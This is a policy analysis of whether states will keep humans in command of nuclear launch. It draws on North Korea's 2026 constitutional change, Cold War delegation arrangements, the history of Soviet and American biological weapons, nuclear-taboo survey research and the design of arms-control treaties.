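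In 2026, North Korea changed its constitutional rule on who may order the use of nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new texts side by side. Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the nuclear command organisation. The article does not provide for an automatic strike. North Korea published the full text online in November, and Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (2026) found that it confirmed the changes reported earlier.

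The Institute for the Study of War calls this the first North Korean mention of delegation and thinks Kim may want his scattered missiles to remain useful if an attack cuts them off. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) calls it "highly probable" that nothing has changed in practice. If the new constitutional article does matter, it is evidence against automation. According to Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, a commander appointed by Kim could now decide on retaliation, so a person would judge the situation after the attack had begun, despite the word "automatic" in the title.

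Kim has good reasons to dislike every option. An official heir could become a rival, and might save himself after Kim's death instead of retaliating. Generals with advance authority might misjudge a confused situation, and Kim replaces his generals often, which suggests he may not trust them. A prepared order lets him keep all the power while he lives, but gives his enemies a strong reason to kill him before he can send it. The problem gets harder as the arsenal grows, because a single prepared plan is less suited to a large, scattered force. Han (2026) estimates in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* that the arsenal has 60 to 100 weapons, with enough material for 7 to 18 more each year.

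### Other ways to make retaliation certain

The United States and Britain have faced the same danger, and both gave the last decision to another person. No arrangement removes the danger completely:

| Arrangement | What it solves | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-delegation | Commanders can retaliate if they cannot reach the leader | A commander may start a war over a misunderstanding |
| Letters of last resort | A submarine has instructions from a dead prime minister | The writer could not know the circumstances, and the commander may know little more |
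| Airborne command posts | Someone survives to send a launch order | Aircraft must be in the air in time, and their take-off can look like preparation for war |
| Missile submarines | Weapons survive, so nobody has to hurry | An order may not reach them, and they are expensive |
| Perimeter with duty officers | The order reaches the missiles even if the usual chain of command is gone | Junior officers decide with almost no information |
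| Fully automated launch | Retaliation needs no surviving person | Nobody can stop a mistake |

American pre-delegation began in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander who lost contact with Washington could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Blair called these arrangements an American version of the doomsday machine that relied less on gadgets and more on people. He noted that they applied in much the same conditions as Perimeter, when commanders had lost contact with national leaders and seen signs of nuclear explosions at home. He traced them up to at least the mid-1980s and presumed they were still in force in 1993.

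People can also receive instructions as rigid as any program. Declassified notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 show that if the president was dead or missing, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was an accident. President Johnson's advisers thought this was a very bad idea, and Johnson approved new orders that allowed a limited response against the country responsible. A machine following the old orders would have been no worse than an obedient general, but a general could have questioned the order to attack China.

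Britain's letters leave more room for judgement. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. The letters may tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, join an allied navy or use their own judgement. Because only the prime minister knows which, an enemy cannot assume that Britain won't retaliate. The commander must first establish that the government is gone, reportedly in part by checking whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This serves the same purpose as Perimeter's test for contact with the General Staff, but the commander can take days over it.

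From February 1961 to July 1990 the US Air Force always had a command plane in the air with a general on board. American command planes can still send launch orders to missile silos and submarines, so they do the same job as Perimeter's rockets, but with people on board. Submarines protect the weapons but still need an order to fire, which is why, in 1993, Blair found Russia still building deep command posts in the Urals with hardened antennas to reach submarines far below the surface. A country with both submarines and a reliable way to reach them has little use for a dead hand, although Russia has long kept missile submarines on patrol and kept Perimeter anyway. North Korea has test-fired ballistic missiles from a submarine and launched a new missile submarine in 2023, but it has yet to show that it can keep such a force on patrol.

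This history gives some support to people who expect restraint. The Soviet Union feared decapitation, had the technology and could have automated the last step in secret without breaking any treaty. By the best available accounts, its most senior soldier still refused. But people who expect states to be tempted can fairly reply that the Soviet Union had automated everything else, and that its restraint depended on three officers and whatever their orders allowed them to decide. They can add that American intelligence watched a test of Perimeter in 1984, but the public didn't learn what it was until 1993. A state that had automated the last step might have kept that secret too.

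## Does restraint survive a rival's cheating? The record of biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. American officials accused Moscow of cheating in 1980, and a Russian president admitted it in 1992, but the United States did not resume making the weapons.

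Scharre uses the example of biological weapons to argue that a country can keep humans in charge of nuclear launch even if others secretly do not. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre spoke only of covert programmes that some countries might have today "on a small scale". The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, so the history is a harder test of the argument than that remark suggests.

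### Why Nixon gave them up

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons", confine its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. He asked for nothing in return, though he hoped other countries would follow. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, traced the decision through declassified records for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They found no sign that the US government had discussed it with the Soviet Union beforehand.

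In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wrote that he was "increasingly concerned" about the country's chemical and biological programmes and about how they looked to the public. In May Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered several agencies to carry out the review that led to the decision. The president's science advisers concluded that, compared with chemical weapons, biological weapons acted more slowly, were less reliable in the field, had less predictable effects and spoiled sooner in storage. The advisers saw little use for biological weapons on the battlefield and only limited use as a deterrent, and recommended that the government stop producing and stockpiling them but keep its defensive research.

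The National Security Council reached much the same view on 18 November, after considerable disagreement. According to the minutes, it judged that the "military retaliatory value" of biological weapons was "not great". It also decided to keep chemical weapons, partly because it thought they deterred other countries from using theirs.

In public, Nixon instead emphasized that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Officials also worried that these weapons were cheap. In 1964 the CIA had estimated that any reasonably modern state would face "few obstacles" to acquiring at least some chemical or biological weapons. In *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Weber, a former senior Pentagon official, recalls the nickname "poor man's atomic bomb." The United States already had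 thousands of nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain if poorer countries learned to kill on the same scale.

Historians give these reasons different weights. Bidgood and Revill stress that the United States, given its nuclear arsenal, had no convincing strategic use for germ weapons, and they treat political pressure and the fear of proliferation as contributing causes. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme they cite, connect the pressure to the Vietnam War, in which American forces were using tear gas and herbicides. Five thousand scientists had signed a petition on the subject, and the army was in trouble for testing nerve agent in the open air and dumping chemical weapons at sea. Jonathan Tucker found that Nixon saw the question as military and political rather than ethical. Nixon was privately dismissive of the later treaty and left the renunciation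 out of his memoirs.

Blowback therefore mattered less to the decision than Scharre's version implies. Nixon stressed it in his speech, but the internal papers that Bidgood and Revill quote focus more on the weapons' low value. When the science advisers called the effects unpredictable, they seem to have meant mainly that a commander could not rely on them. Most of the germs in the American arsenal, such as anthrax and tularaemia, do not spread easily from person to person, so a global epidemic was not the most likely result of using them.

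After years of trials on land and at sea, the US Army believed it could carry out a large-scale biological attack. The United States therefore gave up weapons that probably worked but added little to what it already had. This is encouraging for restraint on automating nuclear launch, because it suggests that a government can turn down a working system if it sees no need for one, although the restraint depends on the government continuing to see no need.

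### A treaty without inspectors

In 1968 Britain suggested that governments deal with biological weapons first, since they would be easier to ban than chemical ones. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering both. American diplomats noticed signs in August 1970 that the Soviet position was changing, and in March 1971 Moscow submitted its own draft on biological weapons alone. On 5 August the two superpowers put forward identical texts. Bidgood and Revill cite a historian's judgement that the two governments "gutted" the British proposal. Both governments seem to have wanted a quick agreement to help their talks on nuclear missiles, which mattered more to them.

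The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, explains that the treaty therefore has no list of forbidden substances. A laboratory's legality depends on the purpose of its work. This lets the ban cover new technology but makes violations hard to prove, since a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Promises of human control over nuclear launch have a similar weakness, because the same software might advise an officer in one country and replace the officer in another.

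The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody a right to inspect. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a likely suspect may hold a veto or have an ally that does. Diplomats spent much of the 1990s drafting a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States refused to support the draft because it might expose military and drug-industry secrets.

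The one remaining measure is a yearly exchange of reports on laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, which members treat as voluntary. The Russian International Affairs Council counts a record 122 reports in 2025, from 65 percent of members, and only 100 in 2026. About a third of the 2026 reports were open to the public.

Members are still pursuing verification. It was one of seven topics before a working group that was due to meet in Geneva in August 2026, according to CBW Events, which follows these negotiations. Donald Trump has proposed at the United Nations that AI could help to enforce the treaty. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) calls the idea "a significant milestone". Software could compare scientific papers, purchases and satellite images far faster than people can, but it could not force a government to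 give access to a closed site.

### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s its leaders approved a much larger effort using new genetic techniques. They placed much of it in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines. Weber told Wiblin and Harris that the Soviet Union increased its investment in 1975, as the treaty came into force. At one point the programme had 50 or 60 facilities and 40,000 or 50,000 scientists and engineers. Its work included contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague, which could have spread back to Soviet cities if used as weapons.

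On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible, but the US government concluded that the outbreak had started at a biological weapons facility. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts that the Soviet government had begun to offer "a few more details" by about 1990.

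The proof came after Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had once thought the meat story might be true, took a team to the city in 1992. The team worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release and compared this with wind records. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Farm animals had died in villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

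By then the programme's scientists had begun to reveal what they knew. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described work far beyond what Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme, ordered an end to it and told a newspaper that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Russia also agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Western visitors never entered the main military laboratories.

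The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk weakens the claim that fear of blowback restrains states. A weapon under development had killed dozens of Soviet citizens, yet the programme kept growing for about another decade. The authorities treated the disaster as a reason to choose a better site, and built a new anthrax plant on the steppe in Kazakhstan, far from any large city. A government that suffered a minor accident with automated launch software might likewise fix the fault and keep the system. Fear of blowback may therefore restrain a state only when its leaders expect the first accident to be unbearable, as they have good reason to with nuclear launch.

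### Why Moscow cheated

Weber's explanation is that the Soviet Union "sought an advantage", knowing that the United States no longer had a programme. A secret arsenal gives a greater advantage when the enemy has disarmed and stopped preparing to retaliate with the same kind of weapon.

Other evidence suggests that Soviet officials thought Washington was cheating too. The United States had tried to prove otherwise. It began destroying its stocks in July 1971, with plenty of press coverage, converted weapons plants to other work, and hosted the Soviet health minister at one of them. Yet Sergei Rogov, who headed a leading Moscow institute for the study of the United States, later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did. Bidgood and Revill report that some Russian scholars still maintain that American weapons research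 continued after 1969.

Some of the disbelief was probably sincere. Alibek wrote in a memoir that he had assumed the Americans had a secret programme until December 1991, when he toured their old weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found them derelict or converted. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, has described an operation in which double agents fed Moscow false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons work. If Soviet officials believed those reports, the deception helped to justify the Soviet programme, which Washington later condemned.

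Some people in the Soviet Union also gained from the work itself. Official doctrine had crippled Soviet genetics for decades, and ambitious biologists could get laboratories and foreign equipment by promising the army new weapons. Once tens of thousands of people depended on the programme for their jobs, even a leader who trusted the Americans would have found it difficult to stop.

The two main explanations contradict each other about whether Moscow thought the Americans were cheating, but either belief led it to keep its biological weapons program. Soviet leaders had an opportunity if they thought the Americans were honest, and an excuse if they didn't. The United States also acted without much regard to what its rival was doing, but it gave its program up. Scharre's reasoning explains both decisions, because each state followed its own estimate of what the weapon was worth. Nothing in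 that reasoning ensures that two states will arrive at the same estimate.

### Who is accused now

The U.S. State Department's annual compliance report (2025), which covers 2024, accuses North Korea of running "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that it also raises concerns about research in Russia and Iran, and about Chinese military work on germs and toxins that has begun to use AI. The 2021 edition used firmer language on Russia, quoted in a bill in the U.S. Congress, and found that the country "maintains an offensive BW program" and was violating the treaty.

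Moscow denies it, and in April 2021 its foreign ministry dismissed that year's report as "information noise" without conclusive evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Most of these findings rest on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and American intelligence has been badly wrong before. In 2003 Washington told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ weapons laboratories, but Iraq had none.

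The number of suspected states has stayed small. In 2005 the State Department named six countries that it thought had or wanted biological weapons: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, cited in a reading list from CGSR (2026), a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that fears of a new arms race are overstated because states have struggled to find effective military uses for these weapons and owning them is politically damaging. They see only a few "persistent problem actors". Weber thinks Russia keeps parts of its old programme on a much smaller scale, though he warns that a small amount of a contagious agent could kill enormous numbers of people.

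Russia makes accusations of its own, mainly about laboratories in Ukraine that received American money. In 2022 it took a complaint to the Security Council, where only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

The charge resurfaced in June 2026 after a press release from the head of American intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) announced evidence that Washington had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. It criticised secrecy and dangerous research but did not allege that anyone was making weapons. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, replied that none of the documents came from finished intelligence and that two of the four slides came straight from a Russian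 disinformation briefing. The Russian International Affairs Council nevertheless cited the release and went on to discuss a claim that the release does not contain, that one of the laboratories held a Soviet-era weapons stockpile.

Some of Russia's complaints have a basis. The council points to three American projects that Washington had left out of its yearly reports. One reproduced a genetically modified strain of anthrax, another rebuilt and tested a Soviet germ bomb, and the third set up a mock anthrax factory. American officials considered the work defensive, since a country needs to know what it might face, but a Russian officer who learned of it could reasonably have wondered whether it was. Similarly, a military that built an automated launch system only to study how a rival's might fail would have trouble convincing the rival of that purpose.

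Both governments still praise the treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "a fundamental cornerstone of global peace and security" in *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention* (Rubio, 2025), and a Russian diplomat described it as one of the pillars of international security in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (Vorontsov, 2025). No government openly claims a right to biological weapons. But a 2026 workshop report from CGSR concludes that the treaty has proved unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members. Those members are also the states that matter most for nuclear launch.

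### How much American restraint proves

The United States has gone 57 years without returning to biological weapons, as far as anyone outside its government can tell. In that time it has accused the Soviet Union of cheating, heard the details from defectors, received a confession and accused Russia again. The treaty lets it withdraw on three months' notice if its highest interests are in danger, but no president has done so. This is good evidence for Scharre's claim that a state can discover cheating and still decide not to copy it.

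The history of chemical weapons suggests why restraint on biological weapons lasted. The United States also stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, but Nixon kept the existing stockpile because his advisers thought it deterred attack. The Soviet Union kept building them, and in 1987, under Ronald Reagan, the United States resumed production, with officials citing the Soviet arsenal as the reason. The United States faced the same rival in both cases but went back to making only the weapon it considered useful for retaliation, which a general willingness to hold back cannot explain.

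American restraint on automating nuclear launch would probably follow the same pattern. It should survive news that Russia or China had automated, as long as officials still thought automation would do little for the United States. If they came to believe a machine would make retaliation much more certain, a rival's cheating might persuade Congress to pay for one.

A more basic problem with using this case as a precedent for restraint without a treaty is that the United States never faced known Soviet cheating while only its own policy kept it from developing biological weapons. Between 1969 and 1975 it held back with no biological weapons treaty in force, but it did not yet know how far the Soviet Union was going. By the time it accused the Soviet Union of cheating in 1980, it was bound by the convention, and in 1990 Congress also made developing biological weapons a crime.

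The treaty's effect was limited, as Scharre could reply, because nobody enforced it and Washington was free to leave. But a president who wanted germ weapons after 1990 would still have had to withdraw from a popular treaty and ask Congress to repeal a law, and the military would have had to recruit scientists for work that most of their colleagues found disgusting. A president who wanted to automate nuclear launch today would face much less resistance.

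The treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but it forced the programme into hiding, which made it slower and more expensive. It also gave Britain and the United States a standard to hold Moscow to once they had a witness. Yeltsin could present his decision to stop as keeping a promise his country had already made, which is easier for a president than giving in to foreign demands. A ban on automated launch might help a later government in the same way, even if an earlier one had ignored it.

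### How far the comparison reaches

In 1969 Nixon could give up germ weapons because nuclear weapons already deterred attack. The United States also has a substitute for automated launch, in forces that would survive a first strike, so the comparison fits it well. It fits less well for a poor country with a few exposed missiles, which is more like the states that might have wanted biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Even a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint, since the Soviet Union built a germ arsenal despite having all the nuclear weapons it could need.

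Secrecy is more useful for biological weapons than for automated nuclear launch systems. A biological attack does the most harm when it is unexpected, because a prepared enemy can stock vaccines and issue masks. The owner therefore gains by hiding the weapon, and a treaty that bans it rewards the state that cheats. An automated launch system meant as a threat has to be announced, so a secret one is useful only for assuring its owner's leaders that retaliation would follow an attack, as Perimeter apparently did.

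| | Covert biological programme | Covert automated launch |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner gains from secrecy | The victim cannot prepare | Nothing for making threats, but leaders can still count on retaliation |
| People involved | Tens of thousands in the Soviet case | Perhaps a few dozen who know how the system works |
| What might give it away | Large plants, test sites, outbreaks, defectors | A defector or a leaked document |
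| What others can do to protect themselves | Vaccines, treatments, early detection of disease | Avoid anything that might set it off |
| A serious accident | An outbreak, possibly a pandemic | Nuclear war |

A covert launch system would also be easier to keep secret. Suppose that each person who understands a secret programme has a chance *c* of revealing it in any year. If *n* people understand it, the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is

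*(1 − c)^(n × t)*.

About 16 years passed between the expansion of the Soviet programme and Pasechnik's defection. If 500 people knew enough to expose the programme and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year, the secret had about a 45 percent chance of lasting that long. With only 50 such people, which may be more than a change to launch software would require, the chance rises to 92 percent. These figures are invented, and people's decisions to talk are not really independent, but a secret is still easier to keep when fewer people know it. The Soviet programme also left physical evidence, since anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk ten years before the first senior scientist defected. An automated launch system could run for decades without leaving such evidence, and inspectors could not easily find the automation in its software.

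The greatest difference is how much a rival's cheating endangers other states. The United States was fairly safe without copying the Soviet germ programme, because it had nuclear weapons to deter a deliberate attack and doctors to treat an accidental outbreak, though smallpox that escaped from a Soviet laboratory could still have spread worldwide. The main danger of a covert launch system is an accident, and the missiles would already have targets. On the figures used earlier, a rival's system adds 0.05 percentage points a year to the risk of nuclear war. If it stayed hidden for 16 years, as the Soviet programme did, it would add about 0.8 points in total, however well the other side behaved.

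Refusing to copy a rival is therefore the right response to covert automation, but it leaves most of the danger in place. Deterrence cannot stop a machine from firing by mistake. The restrained state can make a mistake less likely by giving notice of missile tests through more than one channel, avoiding exercises that look like an attack on the rival's leaders, and leaving the rival's warning satellites and command links alone in a crisis. These precautions are useful even if the rival has not automated its launch decisions. They would be hard to keep up during a war, when an attacker has strong reasons to target command links and may not know that cutting them could trigger an automated launch.

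The Soviet Union may have expanded its germ weapons programme partly because of false reports, spread by the United States, about an American one. A frightened rival might respond in the same way to a bluff about automated launch, by building a real system. It would have good reason to keep that system secret, so the government that bluffed might never learn what it had caused.

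## How unwritten limits on weapons have held or failed

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although no treaty that the nuclear-armed states have joined forbids it. This record is a better test of whether a limit can last without a treaty than American restraint on germ weapons, which was soon backed by one. Scholars disagree about why the limit on nuclear use has lasted, and their explanations lead to different forecasts about whether states will keep humans in command of nuclear launch.

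### Why nobody has used the bomb since 1945

Self-interest does not seem to fully explain why leaders hold back from using nuclear weapons. They may fear retaliation by an enemy or its ally, or ordinary bombs may do the job. But if those were the only reasons, leaders should use nuclear weapons when they have a target worth hitting and an enemy that cannot hit back. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf against opponents with no nuclear weapons of their own, and its leaders considered using theirs each time but did not.

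The political scientist T. V. Paul explains the non-use of nuclear weapons as a "tradition". In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), he argued that leaders hold back partly because the weapons' horrific effects would damage the reputation of any country that used them. CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* explains that a tradition also depends on precedent and reciprocity. A leader who used the bomb would show other countries that they could use it too. Paul thinks states can abandon the tradition under enough pressure.

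Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, gave more weight to morality. Under a full taboo, leaders rule out a nuclear strike without weighing its costs and benefits. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, summarise Tannenwald's account of the Korean War, in which many American officials believed atomic weapons could stop the Chinese advance, but President Eisenhower worried about how people at home and abroad would react. Paul objects that a taboo forbids even discussing the act, whereas nuclear-armed states write plans for using their weapons.

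The three accounts lead to different predictions about what a state would do under pressure to automate nuclear launch. A state that keeps humans in command only out of self-interest would automate once it believed a machine would make it safer. A state that fears for its reputation would hesitate to automate openly, but it could do so in secret, and its reputation would not suffer until the news leaked. Only a moral prohibition would lead a government to refuse a system that it thought would help.

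### What the public would accept

Surveys test the taboo most directly. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans an invented news story about al-Qaeda and nuclear weapons in Syria. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, five groups of about 150 people read different odds of success. One group read that nuclear and conventional strikes each had a 90 percent chance of working. Another read that the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance but the conventional strike was less likely to succeed.

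Americans were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when doing so offered a military advantage. That counts against a taboo because, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out, beliefs about a taboo should not shift easily when costs and benefits change. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly concerned that other states might later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Their reasoning is closer to Paul's tradition than to Tannenwald's taboo.

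Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, posed a harsher choice. In their scenario, the United States is at war with Iran and can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or attack the city of Mashhad to shock the Iranian government into surrender. Some people read that the attack would be a conventional air raid that killed 100,000 civilians, and others that it would be a nuclear strike that killed either 100,000 or two million.

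Sixty-seven percent of respondents preferred the conventional raid to the invasion, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*. When the weapon was nuclear and the death toll the same, about 56 percent did, still a majority. The drop of about 11 percentage points is a rough measure of how much respondents disliked nuclear weapons as such. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that 60 percent approved of the nuclear strike when it killed 100,000 people, and that almost as many approved when it killed two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

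In a separate poll that Sagan commissioned in 2015, only 46 percent of Americans still thought bombing Japan had been right. Many people apparently disapprove of nuclear use in general but accept it when it would save their own country's soldiers. Most would probably also say that a human should decide on a nuclear launch, but that answer may be an equally poor guide to what they would accept in a war.

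Goddard and Larkin report similar results from later studies in Britain, France and Israel, although support fell as civilian deaths rose. But they also report that Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran one of the American experiments with added questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against attacking civilians significantly restrained people.

Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments in the United States and one in India that varied which country used the weapon. People approved of a nuclear strike by an ally about as readily as one by their own government, but were less willing to approve if the attacker was not an ally or partner. The gap also appeared with conventional weapons, so it reflects feelings about the attacker more than feelings about nuclear weapons. If opinion on automation follows the same pattern, a government that automated its launch decisions would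 face little anger from its citizens or allies, and most of the damage to its reputation would be among countries that already distrusted it.

Schwartz also cites surveys with more restrained answers. Russians disapproved more of a nuclear attack on NATO than of a conventional one, and most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea. But all of these targets could retaliate, so fear may explain the answers as well as morality does.

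None of this directly shows what a president would do. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that the experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Leaders may also think differently from voters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 paired experiments in which politicians and other elites nearly always reacted in the same direction as the public, but also note that other studies have found large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions.

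### A rule about how leaders decide

The nuclear taboo, however strong it is, comes largely from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No computer has ordered such an attack, so a taboo against automated launch has no similar event behind it. A nuclear strike would also kill the same people whether a president or a machine launched it, so a moral objection to automation has to concern responsibility or mistakes. Better software weakens the objection about mistakes but not the one about responsibility, and nobody knows how many people would hold to the latter if it put them at a disadvantage.

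Leaders have decided against using nuclear weapons during wars, and the public record of those decisions provides the precedents for the tradition of non-use that Paul describes. The best-known refusal to automate a launch, Marshal Akhromeyev's, was secret, so it set no example for other governments.

By Paul's standard, automating nuclear launch is not taboo, because Lowther and McGiffin have argued openly for an American dead hand since 2019. The one sign of something like a taboo is that Pentagon officials in 2021 could not see why anyone would want AI to make nuclear decisions. Tannenwald regards being taken for granted as a mark of a strong taboo, but people also take for granted things they have never had a reason to question.

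The method of the 2013 experiment would suit this question well. Researchers could tell one group that human command and an automated system each gave a 90 percent chance of retaliating after a surprise attack, and tell another that human command gave only 45 percent. If support for automation were much higher in the second group, that would suggest people give up their preference for human control when it makes retaliation much less likely. The survey would also have to mention accidents, so that respondents could weigh that risk against the chance of retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British people react to a Russian automated threat, but not whether they would want such a system for Britain.

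Goddard and Larkin add that people argue about what a norm means, so a norm can change without anyone openly rejecting it. In their example, a government could use the norm against killing civilians to justify a nuclear strike, by claiming that a small, accurate nuclear weapon spares them. "Human control" is at least as easy to reinterpret, as Lowther and McGiffin's defence of their system shows.

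### Treaties that ask for little

In their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom questioned whether a good record of compliance proves that treaties work. Other scholars had concluded from that record that enforcement mattered little. Downs and his colleagues suspected that governments mostly sign treaties that ask little of them. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement, because nobody gains much by breaking it. As treaties get deeper, each side gains more by cheating while the other complies, so enforcement has to be stronger.

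In a simple version of the argument, a state that cares only about its interests keeps a treaty if

*gain from cheating < chance of getting caught × cost of the punishment*.

On the figures used earlier, automating launch decisions raises a secure state's yearly risk of nuclear war by 0.03 percentage points. Cheating on a ban on automated launch would therefore leave the state worse off, so it would never break the ban, even with no inspectors or penalties. It would also have chosen not to automate if there had been no ban.

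A state that expects automation to cut its chance of being attacked by 0.08 percentage points, but to add 0.05 points of accident risk, gains 0.03 points by cheating. If others have a 5 percent chance of catching it, the punishment has to be twenty times the gain to deter it. Few sanctions would frighten a government as much as an extra 0.6 points of yearly risk of nuclear war.

The same reasoning casts as much doubt on restraint without a treaty. If a state holds back when automation would do it no good, that doesn't show what it will do when automation looks useful. Russia's restraint on ground-launched medium-range missiles is an example. In 2019 the United States left the treaty that banned them, accusing Russia of violating it. Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, but it ended that promise in August 2025.

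Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in Bidgood and Revill's study of unilateral measures, thinks the promise slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he acknowledges the argument that Russia may have lacked the capacity to build the missiles. With automated launch, outsiders similarly can't easily tell whether a state keeps humans in command on principle or is only waiting for better software.

Defenders of treaties reply that a legal commitment gives a state more to lose by reversing course later, so a treaty can matter even if it requires little change when signed. The evidence comes mostly from outside arms control. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had made a legal commitment to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad were less likely to restrict them later than governments that had not. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that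 much of this difference arose because the governments that signed were already the most likely to comply.

Both could be partly right, but for automated launch there is a good case for signing early. A ban would require little change from most nuclear-armed states today, which should make it easier to accept. If better software or a more dangerous rival later makes automation attractive, the same ban will require real restraint without being renegotiated, and a government that wants to leave will have to do so publicly. Enforcement is the weak point, because a state can avoid that public reversal by cheating in secret.

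### Promises that states made alone

Some governments have limited their weapons without waiting for a treaty. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons in 1969 is one case, and three others had very different results:

| Measure | Who followed | What others could check | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | Nobody at the time | Larger explosions, from the tremors they cause | 19 months |
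| American cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | The Soviet Union in about a week, then Russia | Little, with no agreed inspections | Largely, but never as a treaty |
| American pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | More than 30 states, but not Russia, China or India | Debris, which several countries can track | So far |

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and renewed the halt several times. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before he ended the halt in February 1987. Bidgood and Revill found several reasons why the United States refused to join. Ronald Reagan's officials remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly started again three years later. Reagan said the Soviet Union had "finished their tests", while the United States was still building new weapons. Gorbachev had also written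 to Reagan only a day before announcing the halt, which made the offer look like propaganda.

The halt still helped revive talks on testing, and in 1988 the two countries carried out a joint verification experiment. When Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, members of Congress responded with a bill for a temporary American one. The bill became law a year later, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear device since. India and Pakistan have also kept separate promises not to test since 1998, despite repeated crises.

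George H. W. Bush had better luck with timing when he sought nuclear cuts without a treaty in 1991. That August, plotters in Moscow detained Gorbachev for three days, and American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The two countries' recent arms talks had taken about a decade, so Bush acted alone. On 27 September he promised to eliminate American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off ships, whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October.

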